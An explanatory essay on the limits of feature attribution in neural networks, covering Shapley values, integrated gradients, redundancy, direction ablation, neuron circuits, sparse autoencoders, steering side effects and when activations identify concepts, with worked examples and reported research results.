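Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start at the baseline, switch the dimensions to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when dimension i switches. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

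Here S runs over all sets of dimensions that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when the dimensions in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. With either Shapley values or integrated gradients, the attributions add up to f(h) − f(h′), which the other two methods don't guarantee.

An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets of dimensions, which is about 10³⁰ sets for a layer with 100 dimensions. Researchers also fill in the missing dimensions in several ways. Some draw values from other inputs regardless of what S contains, while others draw values that are likely given S. These methods give different Shapley values when dimensions are correlated, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls "the Shapley value" of a feature underdetermined unless the researcher states which method they used.

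For a linear readout, f(h) = Σ wᵢhᵢ, the four methods mostly agree. The slope for dimension i is wᵢ at every h, so with a zero baseline they all give wᵢhᵢ. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes agreement with linear models as a sanity check, because a linear model's weights supply the correct attribution. In the next example, the methods pass this check but still give misleading scores.

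### Scores from a concept that has no effect

Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and stores two concepts, a and b. Concept a lies along a direction u whose entries are all 0.1. Concept b lies along a direction v with 0.1 in its first 50 entries and −0.1 in its last 50. Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. The representation is h = a·u + b·v, and the output is 3a. The coordinates of h sum to 10a because b cancels, so the output is 0.3 times their sum.

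For an input with a = 1 and b = 5, each of the first 50 coordinates is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Each of the last 50 is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and scores −0.12. The scores add up to 9 − 6 = 3, which is the correct output. But a contributes only 0.03 to each score, while b contributes 0.15 or −0.15, even though b has no effect on the output. The next table shows how the scores change when only b changes.

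| Value of b (with a = 1) | Score of each of the first 50 dimensions | Score of each of the last 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 |
| −5 | −0.12 | 0.18 | 3 |

Each score is correct for its own dimension. Setting one of the first 50 coordinates to zero does lower the output by 0.18. But that drop doesn't measure how much the network relied on a concept, because zeroing the coordinate removes a little of a and also disrupts the cancellation of b.

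Short explanations make this worse. Suppose someone keeps 17 of the dimensions that score 0.18 and sets the other 83 to zero. The output is 3.06, close to the full layer's 3, so these 17 dimensions seem to explain the whole layer. However, b supplies 2.55 of that output. With b = −5, the same 17 dimensions give −2.04, while the full layer still gives 3. A test on one input can't reveal this error, so a small set of dimensions needs testing on inputs where the irrelevant concepts vary.

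Averaging scores over inputs helps if the scores keep their signs. If b is 5 as often as it is −5, every dimension has an average score of 0.03. But the average *absolute* score is 0.15, almost all of it from b.

The baseline matters just as much. With a baseline of a = 0 and b = 10, the first 50 dimensions score −0.12 and the last 50 score 0.18, so every score changes sign even though the baseline output is still zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a similar effect in practice, where changing the integrated gradients baseline from zero to the mean can flip the sign of most features' scores. The most useful baseline here is an input with a = 0 and the *same* b. Then b drops out of the difference h − h′, and every dimension scores 0.03. Finding such an input requires knowing which concept to change and how to hold everything else fixed.

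The axioms used to justify Shapley values don't prevent any of this. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists the dummy axiom, which gives zero credit to any feature the model doesn't use. In the example, the output uses all 100 dimensions, so the axiom doesn't apply to any of them, and it doesn't apply to b because b isn't a dimension. Another axiom requires scores to stay the same when a feature's zero point and units change, as in converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. That protects against rescaling a dimension but not against mixing two of them.

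*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a further requirement, that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions. This makes sense for a network's inputs, but none of the four methods meets it for internal dimensions. A second network could compute the same function with a and b each in its own dimension, but one dimension would then score 3 and all the others zero.

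### Credit for directions and subspaces

Attribution works in the example if it gives credit to the concepts' directions. Let w be the vector of readout weights, here 3u. The credit of a direction d with length 1 is the amount of h along d times the amount of w along d:

(h·d)(w·d)

For u this is 1 × 3 = 3, and for v it is 5 × 0 = 0, so a gets all the credit and b gets none.

We can't tell from the sum of the scores which directions are right, because the sum is 3 for every complete set of perpendicular directions. For example, a direction with equal entries over the first 50 coordinates and another with equal entries over the last 50 score 9 and −6, the same as the two halves of the layer.

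When the exact directions are unknown, it is safer to assign credit to a subspace. The plane that contains u and v gets a credit of 3 whichever axes are chosen within it. Someone who has found only the plane can correctly conclude that it accounts for the whole output, without knowing how the credit divides between a and b. The relevant directions or subspaces still have to be found, and several methods search trained networks for them.

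In superposition, interference between the overlapping directions makes even the score for the correct direction partly wrong.

### Redundancy hides importance

The scores above were too large or had the wrong sign. Redundancy causes the opposite error, scores of zero for things that matter. Suppose two dimensions carry the same signal and the output saturates at 1:

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = 1

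Suppose y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), with h₁ = h₂ = 1. The sum is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a small change in either dimension doesn't affect y. Both gradients are zero, so gradient times activation gives zero to each dimension. Ablating h₁ alone leaves y at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same is true for h₂, so single ablation also gives zero to each. But ablating both takes y from 1 to 0.

Shapley values handle this case better. Whichever dimension switches on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. Integrated gradients also gives ½ to each if both dimensions move together from zero, since the output's slope with respect to each dimension is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half.

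For internal units, however, researchers use several versions of integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that changes a single activation and holds everything else fixed. With h₂ fixed at 1, the sum never falls below 1 as h₁ moves from 0 to 1, so this version gives h₁ an attribution of zero.

Ablating groups of neurons would reveal the redundancy, but there are too many groups to try. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that finding the important groups requires ablating every possible combination, which is an NP-hard problem, and that the available shortcuts can miss some. They also note that attribution can identify the neurons that matter for a prediction without revealing which concepts those neurons represent.

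A newer approach learns the scores by testing many groups of components. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component a score and repeatedly draws a random number k. At each step, roughly the k highest-scoring components keep their values, the others move towards their values on a contrasting input, and training adjusts the scores so that the output changes as little as possible. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures how strongly a model still favours the right answer when only the top-ranked components keep their values. The method scored 5.6 on this benchmark, which has no upper limit, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Because training changes many components at once, it can respond to joint effects that a single ablation misses. The method still ranks whatever units the researcher supplies, even if they are mixed dimensions.

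### Removing components one at a time

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) measured joint effects in small transformers that learned to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. Each model had 20 components: 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks, which contain the neurons. The models trained on lists of three to seven numbers, and Ye tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

Ye ranked the components in two ways, by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to their weights and by how much accuracy fell when their output was set to its mean. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting. In one of the ten sorting models, it was −0.18. Setting the output to zero instead gave similar correlations, 0.73 and 0.34.

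Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if the gradient ranks it at least six places higher than ablation does, and a "hidden hero" if the gradient ranks it at least six places lower. In the sorting models, removing the bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.1 percentage points each, which makes them look nearly useless, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In the most extreme model, single removals raised accuracy by half a point on average, but removing all the bloats lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, removing them all lowered accuracy by only 10 points.

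Ye reports that the joint loss is 14 times what the single removals predict, but that prediction is the average single loss, and the sum would be a fairer comparison. The ten sorting models had 35 bloats among their attention heads, or about 3.5 each. If the joint removals covered all of these, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum. This is still strong evidence that the remaining components compensate for the removed ones.

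The experiment is weaker evidence about gradient attribution. Ye measured the gradient with respect to a component's weights, which is often used to decide what to prune from a network, rather than gradient times activation. The redundant components had large gradients, whereas those in the saturated example had none. So the saturated example matches Ye's ablation results but doesn't explain the large gradients.

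*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar gap between single and joint removals in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each feed-forward layer, which contains the neurons, consists of units that multiply two values between 0 and 1 to compute something like "A and B" or "A and not B". Removing these units from all the layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, the usual unit of loss for language models. The increases from removing them from one layer at a time added up to about 3.5 nats.

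Oskin also compared removing a unit with removing a direction. One unit in the first layer distinguishes function tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words, such as names. Disabling it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. To remove the whole distinction, Oskin took out the part of the layer's output that lies along its direction d:

h → h − (h·d)d

Removing this direction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions rather than units in a redundant network, because ablating units systematically understates importance.

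The 100-dimensional example shows why. Removing the direction u takes the output from 3 to 0, while setting a single coordinate to zero changes it by at most 0.18. But the ratios of 148 and 228 don't measure how much more a direction matters than a unit, because they compare the direction with a random one, which probably carries little information.

Ablating a direction can also remove too much. In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, removing the direction of the first leaves the other two on a single line, pointing in opposite directions, so they cancel if both are present. A large effect may therefore come from damage to other concepts that overlap with the one under study.

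### The case for single neurons

The best evidence that spreading does less harm in practice comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues, who looked for circuits in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of internal units that is enough to produce a particular behaviour.

Their main change was to look at the activations inside the MLP block instead of its output. The block expands its input into a wide layer of neurons, applies an elementwise nonlinearity, and then mixes the neurons' activations with a matrix called the down-projection to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of that output as "neurons" and found them much worse than the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. But the output coordinates have no privileged basis, whereas the activations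 before the down-projection do.

The test was subject–verb agreement. The model reads a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the measure m is how much higher it scores "have" than "has". A matching phrase with a singular subject provides the baseline. The researchers scored every unit by integrated gradients averaged over 300 such pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones and set all the others to their mean. They then measured how much of the behaviour remained on 40 new pairs:

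faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

They also ablated the circuit itself and checked that little of the behaviour was left. At similar performance, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

A better attribution rule, RelP, closed most of the remaining gap with SAE features. RelP calculates gradient times activation after freezing parts of the network, such as the attention pattern, at their values for the current input. This makes most of the network linear. RelP also halves the gradient wherever two activations p and q multiply each other, because gradient times activation would otherwise credit the full product pq to both p and q. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

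Activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama, their circuits were still smaller when the researchers used single phrases and a zero baseline, so the result doesn't depend entirely on using pairs that hold the other concepts fixed.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions.

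This evidence rules out the simplest pessimistic view, that every concept spreads too evenly over the neurons for small sets of them to be useful. Arora and colleagues kept a tiny fraction of the neurons and preserved nearly all of the behaviour, whereas keeping 2 dimensions in the 100-dimensional example with the ideal baseline would preserve only 2% of the output. They also tested their circuits by ablating many units together on new phrases, which is a much harder test than comparing individual scores. Some of the earlier case against neurons clearly came from measuring after the down-projection instead of before it, where the neurons are.

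But a small circuit doesn't mean that each neuron carries one concept. Two hundred neurons is still a lot for tracking whether a subject is singular or plural, although the count includes a neuron once for each word position where it matters. Some of the neurons also clearly mix concepts. One that helps with agreement takes positive values for the English word "it" and negative values for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds with one sign to the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and with the opposite sign to plural verbs and nouns in other languages. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

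In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined how interpretable single neurons are by comparing them with the features of transcoders, which are separate networks that learn to imitate an MLP block using only a few active features at a time. A neuron's strongest activations had about as clear a single meaning as a transcoder feature's, but the neurons were more mixed across their whole range of activity. Most people label a neuron by its top examples, so they see only the activations where its meaning is clearest.

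Neurons also missed narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the best neuron and transcoder feature for detecting each. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time. The figure for neurons was close to zero, although they had scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 as detectors. The figure for neurons rose to 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer model with many more neurons divided among "experts". A neuron can therefore help detect a phrase very accurately on a test set without standing for that phrase.

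### Attribution after separating the concepts

If the dimensions in the first example were the concepts a and b, attribution would correctly give 3 to a and 0 to b, and the dummy axiom would guarantee the zero. Several researchers have therefore applied attribution to a representation that another method has already disentangled.

De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, did this for classifiers that take images. An encoder turns an image x into a few latents, z(x), which are the dimensions of a compressed representation, and a decoder x̃ turns latents back into an image. To see what the classifier would do if it knew only some of the latents, they take the rest from another image x′, decode the combination and run the classifier on the result:

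v(S) = average over x′ of f( x̃( latents in S from x, all others from x′ ) )

Shapley values follow from the usual formula, with latents as the players. With five latents there are only 32 sets to consider.

De Mijolla and colleagues checked the method on dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes that vary in five known ways. The classifier was a fixed rule that counted the white pixels in the top half of the picture, so the correct explanation was known. The method correctly credited the shape's vertical position and size, and gave almost no credit to its type, orientation or horizontal position. On handwritten digits, where the rule was whether a digit contains a hole, the latents separated the concepts less cleanly. One mixed stroke thickness with hole size, and another mixed sevens with nines. They acknowledge that this slightly corrupts the explanation.

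Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, trained classifiers directly on disentangled latents and applied the method to medical images. Some retina scans have trimmed edges, which can identify the patient and give a classifier a shortcut. For one healthy retina, a map of important pixels highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture, suggesting that the classifier was using them. Attribution on the latents showed that the classifier relied mainly on the brightness and curvature of a retinal layer, and hardly on the latent for the trimmed edges. Someone who trusted the pixel map might have cropped the scans unnecessarily.

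The compression in this approach loses information, which can lower accuracy, and a person has to name each latent by watching how the decoded picture changes. Klein and colleagues also report that when every digit in the training data had its own colour, the encoder stored digit and colour in one latent. Attribution correctly showed that the classifier used this latent, but couldn't show whether the classifier relied on the shape or the colour.

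Statisticians have tried to correct for correlations without requiring the latents to have names. One standard measure of importance leaves out an input, refits the prediction and records how much worse it gets. If two inputs are identical, leaving out either one costs nothing, so both get zero. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, first convert the inputs X into independent latents Z. The importance of latent j is the variance that remains in the predicted output η(Z) when all the other latents are known:

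φ(Zⱼ) = E[ Var( η(Z) | all latents except Zⱼ ) ]

They then pass this importance back to the inputs according to how strongly each input varies with each latent. Identical inputs now each get full credit, so the scores don't always add up to a fixed total.

Du and colleagues' scores can give credit to a variable that the network ignores. Suppose the output equals X₁, the network ignores X₂, and the two variables are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. In this linear case, the scores match a classical formula, which gives 68% of the credit to X₁ and 32% to X₂. That split is reasonable if the aim is to find where a predictive signal appears in the data. As an account of what the network computes, it violates the dummy axiom, which requires that X₂ get no credit.

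Independence doesn't guarantee that the latents are concepts either. Du and colleagues usually aim for independent latents that follow bell curves of equal width, which have the rotation problem that Eastwood and Williams warned about. Du and colleagues choose among the possible rotations by keeping the latents close to the original inputs, and they say that a different measure of closeness gives a different definition of importance. If a and b are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the two coordinates of the earlier rotated code are already independent. The method then keeps those coordinates as its latents, and each still mixes both concepts.

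## Recovering concepts from a finished network, and the limits of doing so

Most people who want to explain a network can't retrain it, but they can record its representations and search them for directions that correspond to concepts. If they know which concepts they want, they can label examples and fit a direction to each concept. Without labels, they can look for better axes in the existing space or train a sparse autoencoder, which replaces the axes with a much larger set of directions.

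### Directions from labelled examples

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes the usual set-up. Every input has a label for each concept, 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it isn't. The researcher picks a layer, commonly the last one before the output, and splits its activations into those from inputs with the concept and those from inputs without it. The concept vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second. Alternatively, the researcher trains a linear probe to tell the groups apart and uses its weights as the vector.

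These vectors can differ when concepts are correlated. Suppose h = a·u + b·v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. Let a and b each be 1 or −1 equally often, with a correlation of 0.8. Then b averages 0.8 when a is 1 and −0.8 when a is −1. The difference of means for a is therefore 2u + 1.6v, which points 39 degrees away from u. Adding it to a representation would raise b 80% as much as it raises a. A linear probe fitted by least squares gives u exactly, because h·u equals a.

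*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes making the concept vectors perpendicular afterwards. In this example, the vector for b is 1.6u + 2v. Turning the two vectors apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular gives the directions u and v. But this works only because the network stored the two concepts at right angles. If it had stored them 60 degrees apart, the method would introduce a new error.

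### Subspaces that matter to the output

Labels limit the search to concepts chosen in advance, which the network may not use. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) search without labels for the parts of a layer that contribute most to an output.

They start from an ordinary attribution, such as gradient times activation, and divide each dimension's score by its activation to get a vector c. For gradient times activation with a zero baseline, c is just the gradient. If the columns of Uₖ are perpendicular axes of length 1 for a subspace, its credit is

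Rₖ = (Uₖᵀh)·(Uₖᵀc)

This extends the earlier formula for the credit of a single direction. If perpendicular subspaces together cover the layer, their credits still add up to the original total.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average credit. This subspace is spanned by the eigenvectors of E[hcᵀ + chᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues, where E is an average over inputs. Replacing c with h gives principal component analysis (PCA) without subtracting the mean.

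PCA and PRCA pick different directions in the earlier 100-dimensional example, where the output was 3a and ignored b. Suppose a is always 1, and b is 5 or −5 equally often. PCA picks v, the direction of b, because b is larger in magnitude. PRCA picks u, the direction of a, because c is always 3u and the contributions of b average to zero.

But the subspace with the most credit need not be a concept. If b were always 5, the direction with the most credit would be close to u + 0.82v. Its credit would be 9.1, about three times the output, and the rest of the layer would get −6.1.

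Chormai and colleagues tested the subspaces by removing patches from pictures, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and measuring how fast the score for the correct class fell. A lower result means a faster fall, which is better. In a VGG16 image classifier, the result was 5.36 for one PRCA direction, 5.97 for an explanation based on the whole layer, 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction.

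A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several subspaces. It favours subspaces that get high credit on some inputs, and it balances the total credit between them. For a picture of a basketball game, four subspaces highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. DRSA scored 2.81 in the patch test, compared with 4.07 for four random subspaces. Even a random division therefore gave about 60% of DRSA's improvement over the undivided explanation. The test can't establish that each subspace holds one concept, because it measures only which parts of the picture matter.

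### Rotating the whole space

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, tried to separate concepts with a rotation alone. Their method, CEDAR, works on vision-language models such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in a shared space. CEDAR rotates a representation z, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero and rotates the result back:

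ẑ = Uᵀ Πₖ(U(z − m)) + m

Here U is the rotation, Πₖ keeps the k largest coordinates and m is the average representation. Training adjusts U to make ẑ as close as possible to z. It starts with k equal to the total number of coordinates and gradually lowers it to 10. Writing U as exp(A − Aᵀ) makes it preserve lengths, so training can't reduce the error by stretching some coordinates.

The earlier rotated code shows why this can work. A sentence with a = 1 and b = 0 has coordinates 0.71 and 0.71, so keeping only one of them loses half of the squared length. After the right rotation, one coordinate holds all of the squared length because b is 0. The method therefore relies on most concepts being absent from most inputs.

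Kubaty and colleagues name an axis after the word whose text representation lies closest to it. One axis got the name "lure", and the pictures that activated it most showed caught fish and anglers.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR's 768 coordinates with SAEs that had 6,144 features. When each method lost 25% of the variance, CEDAR needed an average of 11.5 active coordinates, while the best SAE needed 4.2 active features. At a loss of 35%, the figures were 2.7 and 1.6. They point out that it takes less information to pick a coordinate from 768 than a feature from 6,144, but even when measured by information, the best SAE did better at every error level they tested.

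The best evidence for the rotation comes from people's judgments of captions. Kubaty and colleagues kept only a few coordinates of each representation, generated a caption from them and asked 21 people whether it described the picture. The captions rarely described the picture unless the representation had been rotated first, in which case they did almost as well as captions from the full representation. This shows that rotation gathers useful information into fewer coordinates. Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent entanglement comes from misaligned axes, but the comparison with SAEs suggests that a larger dictionary captures structure that a rotation misses.

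### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can have far more features than the layer has dimensions, often 16 to 64 times as many. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder turns them back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss:

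L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ| ]

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity, so training favours reconstructing each input from a few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions control the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active features for each input, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps the most active ones across a batch.

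No rotation can undo superposition, but an SAE sometimes can. In the pentagon from the toy model, five concepts share a plane. If each concept is either 0 or 1 and only one is present, the representation's projection is 1 on that concept's direction, 0.31 on each neighbouring direction and −0.81 on the other two. An encoder that subtracts 0.31 before the ReLU leaves only the correct feature active.

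This fails if two concepts that aren't neighbours are present. Their sum has length 0.62 and points along the direction of the concept between them. The encoder then activates the feature for that absent concept instead of the two correct features. The sparsity penalty makes this worse because it is smaller for one feature with activation 0.62 than for two features with activation 1. Larger spaces leave more room between directions, which makes this error less likely.

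SAE reconstructions are also imperfect, so putting them back into a network usually changes its output. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting mixed neurons instead. It collects the inputs that activate a neuron most and calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It then groups similar contribution patterns and creates a subunit for each group, dividing the original neuron's incoming weights among the subunits. The subunits always add up to the original neuron's value before its nonlinearity, so the network's output stays exactly the same. If a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, the split can separate them when their signals arrive from different neurons in the previous layer, but it won't help much when they arrive from the same ones.

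### Decodable concepts that the network ignores

All these methods apart from PRCA and DRSA can find a concept that doesn't affect the output. In the 100-dimensional example, a probe could read b perfectly from the direction v, although the output depends only on a. An SAE would probably find b as well, because reconstructing the activations requires b. Chormai and colleagues criticized methods that fit labels or the statistics of activations for this reason.

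Defenders of these methods reply that interventions can test whether the network uses a concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) builds such a test into the search for a rotation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the rotated coordinates from one run into the other and lets the network finish. If those coordinates hold the concept, the output should change as it would if only that concept had changed. Training adjusts the rotation to make the output match this prediction as often as possible. In the 100-dimensional example, copying the coordinate along u changes the output, but copying the one along v does not.

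The test rotates the representation and then copies coordinates, so it assumes that the concept lies in a flat subspace. If the concept lies on a curved surface, even the best rotation will give imperfect results. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* notes that a nonlinear transformation may then work better, but is hard to find.

A successful intervention shows only that a direction affects the intended concept. The same direction might affect several other concepts, so researchers need to measure those too.

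### Steering one concept moves others

Mueller and colleagues did this with sentences that had four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, such as "The expert announces the parameters in recent days" (active, present, neutral, science).

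The researchers varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with linear probes and with SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

Probes matched the concepts much better than SAEs did until the correlation reached 0.9, where the probes' performance fell sharply. So anyone who already knows which concepts to look for should probably label examples and train probes.

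The SAEs had high disentanglement scores (D) but low completeness scores (C), so each concept was spread over many features. To see how many, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only k features. Accuracy levelled off at around 10 features per concept for most kinds of SAE, but was still rising at 50 for ReLU SAEs. These are large numbers for concepts as simple as past tense, and anyone who reads or edits only one feature will miss much of the concept.

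They then steered the models. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", they took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so that only the change to the feature could affect the result. A probe on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The selectivity of a feature is

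|change in its own value| / Σ |changes in the values of the other concepts|

A selectivity of 1 means the target moved as much as all the values of the other concepts combined. The score has no upper limit. The table gives the average over features.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
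| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.25 means that the other values together moved four times as much as the target. For a tense feature, that total covers nine values (two for voice, three for sentiment and four for domain), so each moved only 44% as much as the target on average. That is still a large side effect for features that had looked cleanly separated when measured by D. Some features were much more selective than average, and the best scored 1.29.

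One possible reason for the gap is that D and steering test different parts of the SAE. D depends on what a feature's activation predicts, and the encoder computes that activation. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the representation, and D does not measure whether that direction also affects other concepts.

Another possibility is that the researchers steered the wrong features. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding that the features that detect a concept in a model's input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with features chosen by gradient attribution. Steering these features moved the targets more but was slightly less selective.

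Steering two features together changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Across the SAEs and models, these sums explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the actual changes. Effects would add perfectly in any linear network, so this result doesn't show that the features are independent. If the log-odds of a concept are w·h, adding the vectors s and t to h changes them by w·s + w·t, however many concepts s and t each affect. Steering can therefore still change other concepts, although additivity makes these side effects easier to predict.

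Such side effects can arise even when a method keeps all the information, as with the rotated code. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* gives the general rule that if a method recovers the concepts only up to an unknown linear mixture L, a vector meant to change concept k by 1 changes each concept j by Lⱼₖ.

The experiment covers only four concepts in rather artificial sentences, and setting a feature to five times its maximum is a strong intervention. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often steering fails in practice, but they do refute the assumption that a high D score guarantees clean control.

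### When activations determine the concepts

A method can't reliably find the right concepts if several sets of concepts fit the activations equally well. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) give four sets of conditions, each sufficient to rule this out. They assume that a picture has K concepts with values z, and that the network stores them in K dimensions as h = Bz, where B is an unknown invertible matrix. The aim is to recover z up to order and scale.

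| Method | What it assumes about the concepts | What it assumes about B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | They are uncorrelated and have unequal variances | It stores them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | They are independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | Nothing more |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Small changes in different concepts affect different pixels | Nothing more |
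| Independent mechanisms | Small changes in different concepts have perpendicular effects on the pixels | Nothing more |

The two methods based on mechanisms allow concepts to be correlated and to have any distribution, because they use the network's gradients instead of the concepts' statistics. They also assume that the network doesn't respond to any change to a picture that the concepts couldn't have caused.

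The independent mechanisms method also requires that the relative strengths of the concepts' effects differ between pictures. Leemann and colleagues explain this with a sky divided into left and right halves. If both halves always affect the picture equally strongly, dividing the sky into upper and lower halves fits just as well.

The theory held for simple generated pictures. When each concept changed different pixels with equal strength, the disjoint method scored a perfect 1.00 and the independent method 0.24. When the pictures showed a single bar that varied in colour, width and position, the independent method scored 1.00 and the disjoint method 0.26.

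Concepts were harder to recover from real encoders. Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of coloured shapes. With uncorrelated concepts, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint method 0.37. Under the strongest correlation, the disjoint method did best but scored only 0.44. The original axes scored 0.24. Choosing a method therefore requires knowing something about the concepts in advance, and even a well-chosen method may recover them poorly.

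None of these results covers superposition, because they assume no more concepts than dimensions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the problem more generally. It defines an explanation as a distribution over concepts and a rule, possibly random, for how concepts produce activations. Two explanations can predict the same activations but differ in which concepts they say are present.

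In their simplest example, a layer has two states, u and v, and each occurs half the time. One possible explanation is that one concept always produces u and another always produces v. Another is that concept A, present three quarters of the time, produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept B, present the remaining quarter of the time, always produces v. Both explanations predict u half the time, so collecting more activations can't show which is correct. Under the first, v always indicates the same concept, but under the second, it is equally likely to come from A or B.

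Their main theorem reduces identifiability to comparing two sets of assumptions, one about the concepts' distribution and the other about how concepts produce activations. Each set allows some ways of replacing the concepts with others. If the only replacements that both sets allow are harmless, such as reordering, the activations determine the concepts. ICA, for example, assumes a linear code, which allows any invertible mixture of the concepts, and independence, which rules out all but reordering and rescaling.

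This gives a clear test for any new method, but the assumptions behind it still have to be true of the network. That is difficult for SAEs because, as Korznikov and colleagues note, classical results on sparse dictionaries do not guarantee a unique solution under weak conditions.

### Different runs, different features

SAEs learn different features when researchers repeat the training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across runs. They found similar differences between runs in three language models. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active features.

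A blog post by EleutherAI reports that about 53% of features matched between two TopK SAEs. Smaller SAEs agreed more than larger ones, and many features that appeared in only one run were still interpretable. So a clear label isn't evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

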